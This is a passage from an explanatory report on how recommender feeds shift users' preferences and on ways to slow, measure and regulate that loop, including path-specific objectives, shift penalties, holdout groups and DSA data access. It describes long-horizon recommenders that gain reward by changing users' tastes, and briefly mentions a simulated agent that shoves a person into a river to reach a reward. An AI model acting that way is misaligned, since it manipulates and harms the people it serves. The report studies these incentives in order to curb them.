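Retraining every 30 sessions has the longest doubling time of the three changes that leave the loop unstable, but Ana still ends up wanting only one topic. The cap greatly affects the outcome without slowing the early growth, so anyone who judged these changes by a few weeks of data could easily pick the wrong one.

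Lowering k to 1 would also stop the growth. The feed would show topics in proportion to Ana's interest, so the app wouldn't need to add anything just for balance. This is the neatest remedy in the model, but it requires an accurate measure of her interest. If the app estimates her interest from raw clicks, which depend on what it showed her, the data loop can bring the exaggeration back.

Facebook's experiment with borderline videos and the X experiment with hostile posts, both run on real feeds, had some success. But neither lasted more than three weeks or measured whether people's tastes stopped drifting.

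Diversity limits also depend on how engineers define categories. An app could obey a 70% cap on feud videos and still fill the remaining 30% with cooking clips in which two chefs shout at each other. Defining topics more narrowly catches more repetition but interrupts more viewing that people would have enjoyed. A limit applies equally to Marek's love of jazz and Lena's run of disease clips, since both are concentrated interests.

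Signals other than engagement, such as Lena's taps on "not interested" or her answers to a survey, could help with that. If the ranking gave them enough weight, it could cut her clips without cutting Marek's jazz. But few people answer surveys, so a model has to predict most of the answers, possibly from the same viewing records that caused the trouble.

Stated wishes can also act as an anchor. Suppose Ana once asked for equal amounts of both topics, and the app fills 20% of her feed to match. The arithmetic is the same as for the reserved 20% in the table, but the even split is Ana's choice instead of an engineer's. Someone who had asked for mostly cooking would get mostly cooking in that part of the feed. But if the app keeps updating Ana's stated wishes and they shift along with her viewing, that 20% will shift too and do less to slow the loop.

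### Removing the reward for changing people

Changing the training objective addresses a different problem. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement may get more of it by making people easier to satisfy. The simplest remedy is myopic training, which rewards only immediate engagement, but this gives the system no credit for recommending a slow serial that people will be glad they started. Testing models on live users can also reintroduce the long-term incentive. Myopic training also doesn't prevent accidental shifts, such as the growth of Ana's leaning in the illustrative model.

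*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes keeping the long horizon but no longer rewarding the system for changing preferences. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. The system should be able to respond to the delicate part but have no incentive to control it.

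Their method scores an action a by asking how much reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action:

value of a = expected total reward, given a and Z(default)

Z is the delicate part, here the user's preferences. The objective is "path-specific" because it counts an action's effects along some causal paths, such as better service, and ignores its effects through Z.

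In the example with two evenings, an ordinary long-horizon app showed Ana a feud clip on Monday because the clip would get 0.3 clicks then and lead to 0.8 on Tuesday. With cooking as the default, a path-specific objective credits the feud clip with 0.3 clicks on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, because 0.5 is the most the app could get on Tuesday if Ana hadn't changed. That total of 0.8 is less than the 1.0 for cooking, so the app shows cooking. If Ana came to love feuds because of her new flatmate, the app could still show her feuds.

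It could also, in principle, show her a feud clip to find out whether she already likes such clips, since learning her preferences doesn't require changing them. This would make the objective less restrictive than myopia. But the platform has to know whether a recommendation would reveal her preferences or change them, and it often can't tell from engagement logs.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea with a simulated agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can barge the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The path-specific agent takes the long way, but if the person has ended up in the river by accident, it uses the short path. (The person's treatment by the second agent still leaves something to be desired.)

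They then used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to win users' loyalty by serving them well. They tried three ways of estimating how interests would otherwise have developed: holding them fixed, assuming a simple rule for their drift, and simulating a random recommender. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving recommenders between copies of the environment, looked better at first but eventually produced more drift because it made the recommender more accurate.

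None of the three versions stopped the drift. The simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed interests faster because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because an algorithm that may only have been promoting engaging posts shifted people's views within seven weeks.

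Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure path-specific effects, because that would require observing the same person both with and without the change in preferences. To estimate them, a platform would need a model of how its users change.

### Predicting shifts and penalising them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a platform might build such a model and use it before releasing a new recommender. The paper represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a similar list, x. The product x · uₜ is the item's value to the user. At each step, the recommender shows several items and the user picks one.

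The platform can't see preferences, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from past lists of recommendations and the choices the user made from them. They then use an assumed rule for how people choose to predict the user's next choice from that estimate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the data.

To test a new recommender, they run this process forward. The network estimates Ana's preferences, the new recommender produces a list, and the model simulates her choice and adds it to her history. The network then estimates what she would want next. Repeating this for many simulated users shows how the new recommender would change their preferences, without exposing real users to it.

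The platform still has to decide which changes are a problem. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts and instead name some "safe shifts" that they have reason to trust. A recommender that takes users far from these deserves further investigation. The distance is

D = sum over t of the expected value of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

Here xₜ is the item the user picks under the new recommender, uₜ is what she wants by then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what she would have wanted if her preferences had followed a safe course. If Ana values a feud clip at 0.8 but would have valued it at 0.3 on the safe course, that clip adds 0.5 to the distance. A large total means that much of her enjoyment depends on how the recommender has changed her preferences.

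The researchers use two safe courses for preferences. In the first, which they call very crude, preferences stay as they were at the start. The second, their natural-shift baseline, would ideally describe how people's preferences would develop if they could access and take in all content. Since nobody can, the researchers substitute the preferences people would develop under random recommendations.

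The penalised recommender then maximises the equally weighted sum of three scores. The scores measure the value of its recommendations under users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

The experiment used simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Most users' preferences started near 130 degrees. Users tended to adopt preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, and their choices were more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees. The researchers trained the network on three-quarters of 10,000 histories, each ten steps long.

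A long-horizon recommender without a penalty drove most users' preferences into one region, and a myopic one did so to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The table gives the total scores when the researchers used the users' true preferences.

| Whose preferences judge the recommendations | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
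|---|---|---|---|
| Users as they have become | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one on the combined measure, and the myopic one scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender won partly because it was trained to maximise that measure. The numbers in the second column are more informative. Users were happiest with the ordinary long-horizon recommender when judged by their new preferences, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by their original ones.

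A real platform would have to rely on the learned model instead of true preferences. When the researchers trained both long-horizon recommenders inside that model, the penalised one still had a much higher true score, 15.52 against 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that recommender look much safer than it was.

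The team used a simulation because it needed users whose preferences it could look up. Old logs can't show how people would respond to a new recommender, and researchers can't observe the true value of uₜ in real people to check their estimates. The team also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, which may not be true of every platform. Real preferences depend on beliefs about the world and on what the feed contains, so learning how they change might take much more data, from more varied recommenders. The method also needs the right rule for how people choose, though a somewhat wrong rule did little damage in the simulation.

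A platform could test part of the method by predicting how people will behave under a new feed and then giving that feed to a small random group. Correct predictions would support the model of preference change without proving it, since several descriptions of Ana's tastes can predict the same clicks.

The penalty would also discourage good changes in taste. Marek would probably not have come to love jazz by hearing random tracks, so his new taste counts as a departure from both safe courses. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, because nobody can list every safe shift in advance.

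### Giving users the controls

Users could correct some of these mistakes themselves if the controls work and people use them. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested unusually detailed controls in an experiment conducted between September and December 2021.

The researchers recruited 102 American voters and asked each to vote 30 political news articles up or down, which took about an hour. The recommender retrained after every vote. Half of the participants could only vote, while the other half also had sliders that showed the system's current estimate of their interests and political leaning on eleven topics and let them change it. They could ask for less about taxes, for example, or for more conservative articles on immigration. The page with the sliders opened automatically after every five articles.

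The researchers scored how extreme each person's 200 top-ranked articles were, from 0 (neutral) to 2. The average score fell by 0.20 for people with sliders and 0.08 for people without them, a difference that could easily be chance. But the change with sliders depended on where people started. Among people whose recommendations were highly extreme at first, those with sliders lowered their score by 0.40, while the score changed little for those without. Among people who started with the least extreme recommendations, the score rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell slightly without them.

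Political variety fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. People used the sliders to get closer to what they wanted, which was often a narrower selection. They also reported enjoying the system less, although they felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work.

The details are uncertain because there were only about 34 people in each starting category and many comparisons. None of the differences between the two groups would pass the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple tests. The automatic page also makes the result a generous estimate of an ordinary settings menu's effect. Liu and colleagues measured what the system recommended, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

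Controls are most useful for someone like Lena, who knows what she doesn't want. They do less for Ana if the feed has already changed what she would ask for. A reset has a similar limit, because it clears the platform's record of her but doesn't change her tastes. Suppose her interest in feuds has reached 0.76 in the illustrative model. If a reset gives her one evenly split session before the feed relearns her interest, that interest is back to 0.76 two sessions later. If the app keeps the split even for ten sessions, her interest falls to about 0.59 and takes about 14 more sessions to return. A reset that left her following the same accounts would do even less.

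A default setting affects even people who never open the settings menu. About three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, though many may have preferred it. A different default could therefore slow the loop for far more people than an optional setting could, but it would also affect people like Marek, who are happy with a personalised feed.

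### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A platform can also try to persuade people to use it less. One of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users, tried this from 29 April to 6 May 2022. It asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep (Luo, Yao and Zhang, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, posted June 2026).

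It randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small bonus to the scores of these videos until one appeared in their feed. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the treatment group and 100,000 others. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Overall use remained about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

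Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. The platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The campaign showed them a celebrity, their responses entered the training data, and the system started recommending more of what they enjoyed. After the campaign, the treatment group's feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and celebrities, and fewer about books and cars. In general, the more closely a topic was associated with celebrity videos beforehand, the more its share rose.

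The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. Celebrity videos rose from 2.03% to only about 2.06% of recommendations during the campaign. Even if the whole rise came from people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, celebrity videos would have made up only about 2.2% of their recommendations. Such small changes seem unlikely to have kept so many people awake. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better choices within each topic, but acknowledge they can't rule out that people became more attached to the platform in general.

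If their explanation is right, the campaign worked through discovery and the data loop, and didn't need to change anyone's tastes. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about adding a measure meant to slow the loop while the system keeps learning. A reminder shown outside the feed, with responses to it kept out of the training data, might avoid the problem that Luo and colleagues describe.

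### Why a platform might not adopt a brake that works

The platform in that experiment earns money from advertisements, commissions on virtual gifts to live-streamers, and commissions on sales, all of which depend heavily on how much people use the app. A successful sleep campaign would have cost it some of that income, and other ways of slowing the loop have the same drawback. People who switched to a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram spent about a fifth less time there. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

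A company might accept a loss now if it expected users to stay longer as a result. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports that expectation, since people in it eventually stop opening an app they regret using. But a rival that hasn't made the same design changes may attract those users in the meantime, and the company has to be able to detect the long-term benefit.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes how the usual live tests of design changes tend to favour the system already in use. Suppose a company tries a more varied feed on 1% of its users. The shared model still learns almost entirely from the other 99%, whose behaviour reflects the old feed. The new feed may need varied data from all users before it works well, so the test can understate its benefits and the company may drop it.

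Companies can adopt some changes that slow the loop without giving up engagement. When Facebook reduced borderline videos, for example, interactions increased. But companies then decide which changes to keep by their effect on engagement. The Chinese platform's sleep campaign was a success by the measure that matters most to the platform, total use.

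## How to monitor a loop that is already running

The Chinese video platform could tell that its sleep reminders were keeping people up because it had randomly left most of its users out of the campaign. The campaign overlapped with the May Day holiday, so anyone who looked only at total late-night use could have blamed the holiday. Monitoring a recommender requires the same kind of comparison over a much longer period, and it has to measure what people want as well as how long they watch.

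| Instrument | What it can detect | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term holdout group | Differences that build up between people with and without the current feed | Effects that reach both groups | The platform |
| Switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others | Whether an effect appears, and whether it outlasts the feed that caused it | Changes slower than the test | The platform, or outsiders if the app offers a choice of feeds |
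| Frozen older model | What retraining has added | Changes the old model was already causing | The platform |
| Repeated surveys | Changes in what people say they want | The cause, unless people got different feeds at random | Anyone who can recruit users |
| Automated test accounts | How the feed responds to fixed behaviour | Any change in people | Anyone, unless the platform blocks the accounts |
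| Donated data | What real people saw and did over time | What they would have seen otherwise | Anyone with users' consent |

A regulator can run surveys and test accounts itself. It can't assign a random group of users to a different feed, but the DSA lets the European Commission demand a platform's data and an explanation of how the platform tests its recommender. The Commission can also ask about any holdout group the platform has.

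### Holdout groups and frozen models

When Twitter introduced an algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. Its researchers later used this holdout group to measure how much the algorithm amplified politicians' posts. They compared 11,617,373 accounts in the holdout group with 46,470,596 that had the algorithm, according to The Conversation's *Twitter’s algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. For example, if 2% of the holdout group and 3% of the others saw a party's posts, the algorithm amplified that party's posts by 50%. In six of seven countries, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

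That result is about exposure. Twitter could also have asked both groups the same questions to find out whether years of algorithmic ranking had changed anyone's politics, but the published study didn't include a survey.

A frozen model answers a narrower question, which is how much of a change comes from retraining. Suppose engineers keep a copy of the model behind Ana's app in January. In June, they have both the old and the new model pick 100 clips for her from the same catalogue, once using her viewing history up to January and once using her history up to June. The number of feud clips might be:

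| | History up to January | History up to June |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 30 | 45 |
| June's model | 40 | 60 |

Ana's recent behaviour alone adds 15 feud clips, retraining alone adds 10, and combining the two adds another 5. The engineers can measure these effects without changing what anyone sees. But they can't tell from the results whether Ana's tastes have changed, because her recent behaviour depends partly on what the app showed her.

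To find out whether retraining makes the change larger, as Premise 2 claims, the platform could leave a random group on January's model for six months and then survey everyone. A larger shift among people with the retrained model would be evidence that it does. None of the field experiments on attitudes tested this. The main difficulty is that a frozen model gets worse at handling new clips and crazes, so some of the difference between the groups would come from the frozen group's staler feed.

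### Tests that outsiders can run

The X experiment found an effect from switching the algorithm on but not from switching it off, so a platform that tested only removal could wrongly conclude that its feed had no influence. A fuller test would have four groups: one that keeps the algorithmic feed throughout, one that keeps the chronological feed throughout, and two that switch, one in each direction. The platform would survey all four groups again months later.

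Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help because X let users choose their feed. Researchers in the EU could similarly pay people to use the non-profiled feed that Article 38 of the DSA requires. The experiment would fail if the app kept switching participants back to the default feed, as Facebook and Instagram did to Dutch users.

Researchers can also compare two feeds for the same person. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) uses "counterfactual feeds" to compare what a real Twitter user's algorithmic feed contained with what the same user would have seen at that moment with the algorithm off. This isolates the ranking's current effect, but it can't remove the influence of past recommendations on whom the user follows.

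Surveys can reveal things that neither feed contains, such as whether users want the posts they see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. An engagement log would have suggested the opposite, because the algorithm selected those tweets for their predicted engagement. But a survey repeated every year without random assignment would measure only preference drift, and couldn't separate the effect of Ana's app from that of her new flatmate.

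Researchers using test accounts have found that TikTok's feed narrows quickly and then levels off, but these accounts have no preferences of their own, so they can't show whether the feed changes what people like. Donated histories come from real people, such as the 100 TikTok users in Masood and colleagues' study. If donors also answered the same questions twice, researchers could look for links between what people saw and how they changed. They still couldn't separate the feed's influence from the other reasons why people who are keen on a topic see more of it.

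### How many people a test needs

The usual standard for planning an experiment is 80% power at 5% significance. If there is no real difference between the groups, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time, and if there is a difference of the expected size, the test will find it 80% of the time. For two equal groups, surveyed once, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

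The difference, measured in standard deviations, is d. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

Suppose a feed moves people's views by a steady 0.01 standard deviations a month. The last column gives the time until the difference is large enough to detect with groups of each size.

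| Difference (standard deviations) | People in each group | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,090 | 12 months |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 5 months |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 2 months |
| 0.01 | 156,800 | 1 month |

To detect a slow shift, a team must therefore run a very large test or wait a long time. A team with 1,090 people in each group would probably find nothing after three months, and could easily report that the feed was harmless. By the time that team could reliably detect the shift, the feed would have shifted people as much as X's algorithm did.

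Surveying the same people before and after an experiment reduces the number of people needed, by roughly half if their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7 and the analysis adjusts for the earlier ones. Even so, outsiders will struggle to find small effects. With two equal groups and one survey, an experiment with 9,386 people, as many as Stray and colleagues had, can reliably detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. Platforms have enough users to detect smaller differences. Twitter's holdout group had nearly 2 million accounts active each day, and survey answers from only 2% of them would have been enough to detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations.

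Effects on small vulnerable groups are harder to detect. Suppose a feed shifts a vulnerable 1% of users by 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect, and no one else. The average then shifts by only 0.005 standard deviations, and a test would need about 627,000 people in each group to detect it. Testing only the vulnerable users would take just 63 in each group, although researchers would have to screen about 12,600 people to find them. They would have to do this screening before the test starts, because the feed could affect who looks vulnerable afterwards.

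When nobody knows which users are affected, it is better to count extreme cases than to compare averages. For example, if the share of users who report daily distress about their feed rises from 1% to 1.5%, comparing two groups of about 7,700 users each is enough to detect the increase. This works only if someone has identified the right kind of extreme case to count.

### What spoils the comparison

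The algorithm also affects what people in a holdout group see. Creators make more feud videos because the algorithm promotes them, and users repost the best ones, some of which reach the holdout group's chronological feeds. Suppose the algorithm raises interest in feuds by 0.10 standard deviations among its own users and by 0.04 in the holdout group. The measured difference will be 0.06, and detecting it will take nearly three times as many people as detecting a difference of 0.10.

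A platform can reduce the problem by assigning whole towns to one of the two feeds, so that most of a person's friends have the same one. But people in the same town resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. With 1,000 people surveyed per town and a correlation of 0.01 between neighbours' answers, the test needs 11 times as many people as it would if they were assigned individually. Detecting a difference of 0.12 would take about 12,000 people in each group. Some of the problem would remain, because creators in one town make videos for people in all of them.

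People also don't drop out at random. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people, 300 of them keen on feuds, and nobody's taste changes. In the holdout group, 150 of the keen people get bored and leave, along with 50 others. Only 19% of those who remain are keen, compared with 30% in the other group, so the algorithm appears to have created a taste for feuds. The remedy is to survey everyone in the original groups, including those who have deleted the app, but this is expensive and never reaches everyone.

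The most serious problem for a regulator who arrives late is the lack of an untouched baseline. Someone who joins a holdout group today may have used the algorithm for eight years, and the X experiment suggests that switching it off may not undo its effects. The best substitute is a comparison among new users, in which a platform could randomly give some of them a simpler feed from their first day. New users are younger than average, though, and the algorithm has already influenced the creators and friends they encounter, so the comparison would miss that part of its effect.

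Platforms can avoid much of this with a new feature by withholding it from a random group of users from the first day, as TikTok could have done with the rewards in TikTok Lite. The DSA already requires a risk assessment before such a launch, which would be a natural time to choose that group.

### What TikTok measured

In its 2025 risk assessment under the DSA, TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly watching similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can harm people even if every video follows the rules. Its main safeguard is a set of dispersion models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may become problematic when repeated. Isola points out that in the assessment TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

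TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It supports the lower rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so even if it removed every prohibited video immediately, Lena, the teenager frightened by disease clips, would see as many of those clips as before.

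TikTok also counts how many people use its tools, but that is a poor measure of whether the tools work, because someone can set a screen-time limit and dismiss it every night. The ratings cover a whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which includes dangerous challenges and social comparison, so they don't show how TikTok rated repetition on its own.

Other platforms have the same problem. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) reviewed platforms' assessments and criticised a lack of relevant metrics, data and evidence for the companies' claims. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk I* compares Meta's and TikTok's assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits, and finds significant gaps between the companies' public claims and the evidence of how they address the risks. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services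 Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that the 2026 assessments, which platforms began publishing late in the year, don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe. In its assessment, TikTok reports labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but leaves unclear what share of all AI-generated videos that was.

### An outcome measure and an alarm

Isola's test of a safeguard's effectiveness is whether it gives teenagers fewer and shorter harmful runs of recommendations. To apply it, a platform would need a list of themes that can do harm through repetition, such as illness, sadness and body image. For each account, it would record how many recommendations were on a listed theme, how long the longest run was, and how many arrived after the user had asked for fewer. It would also ask a random sample of users whether they wanted more of these videos, fewer or the same number.

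Those figures need a comparison, so the platform would keep a random group of teenagers on a feed that responds to what they say they want and ignores how long they watch. The main measure could be the share of all teenagers in each group who ask for less of a listed theme and still get more than 20 clips on it in a week. The share should include teenagers who never asked for less, because the feed affects who asks.

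An alarm rule could require the platform to compare the share on the ordinary feed with the share on the holdout group's feed every month. The alarm would go off if the ordinary feed's share exceeded the holdout group's by more than half a percentage point across the whole 95% confidence interval, two months in a row. The platform would then have 14 days to move all teenagers to the holdout group's feed and send the figures to the regulator. It could bring back watch time only after it had changed the ranking and a new test had stayed below the threshold for two months.

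If the true shares are 1% in the holdout group and 2% on the ordinary feed, the alarm would almost certainly go off with 100,000 teenagers in each group. The platform can calculate the shares from its logs, so it doesn't need to survey that many people.

Requiring two months in a row guards against false alarms. If a platform tests at 5% significance every month and nothing is wrong, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two in a row cuts this to about 3% if each month's result is independent. (The true figure would be somewhat higher, since the same teenagers appear each month.)

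The threshold is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate. Half a percentage point is 5,000 teenagers in every million, which someone may reasonably think is too many. The regulator should set the threshold before anyone sees the results. People outside the company should choose the themes and check how the company sorts the clips. Otherwise engineers could meet the threshold by moving disease clips into a category called "science".

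To detect a change in preferences, the platform could survey both groups twice a year, with at least 6,270 people in each, and raise an alarm if their answers to a fixed set of questions moved apart by 0.05 standard deviations. That would also happen if the feed had introduced thousands of people like Marek to jazz, so the alarm should lead to an investigation, including a test that switches the feed on and off, rather than an automatic change in the ranking.

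### Researchers' access under Article 40

A company that monitors its own recommender system has a reason to suppress warnings, so outsiders need a way to check. They used to rely on tools that platforms provided voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later.

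Article 40 of the DSA legally requires platforms to share data with researchers instead of leaving access to the platforms' goodwill, at least for research on systemic risks in the EU. Researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, and they don't have to belong to a research organisation. For non-public data, they must become "vetted researchers" by applying to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that handles such requests. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

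Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) sets out who qualifies for data access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research mainly to support its public interest mission. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data, protect it, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. A team that wants to compare TikTok with Instagram must submit a separate application for each platform.

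*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, gives a wide range of data as examples, including individual users' histories of what they saw and how they engaged, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions of a feature). A researcher could use the histories to count how many similar videos in a row TikTok's dispersion models allowed, and the test results to see which changes to the ranking the company tried and rejected.

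The coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request, and can take longer if it gives reasons. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator has another 15 days to answer. If the platform disagrees, it can ask for mediation, which the coordinator may decline and which can take up to 65 working days, including the time to request and arrange it. The whole process can take about eight months even if everyone meets their deadlines.

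In practice it has taken longer. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, for TikTok data about the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They were rejected on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of the seven criteria, and hadn't proved that they worked at universities because their documents were in the wrong language. They accept much of the blame, and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

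By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access. Coordinators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Weller also said that the catalogues in which platforms must list their data are highly superficial.

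Access to public data works better but varies by platform. X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. The Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

Some delay is reasonable, since a record of everything Lena has watched is extremely private. But the safeguards could also make a mistake in an influential study hard to catch, because vetted researchers are not allowed to share the data with other teams or with the reviewers of their papers.

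Article 40 also covers only data a platform already has. A researcher can request the results of a holdout experiment but can't make the company run one, and a platform that has never surveyed its users about what they want has no answers to share. A regulator that wants to know whether feeds change people would therefore have to get platforms to keep holdout groups and survey them years before anyone applies for the results.
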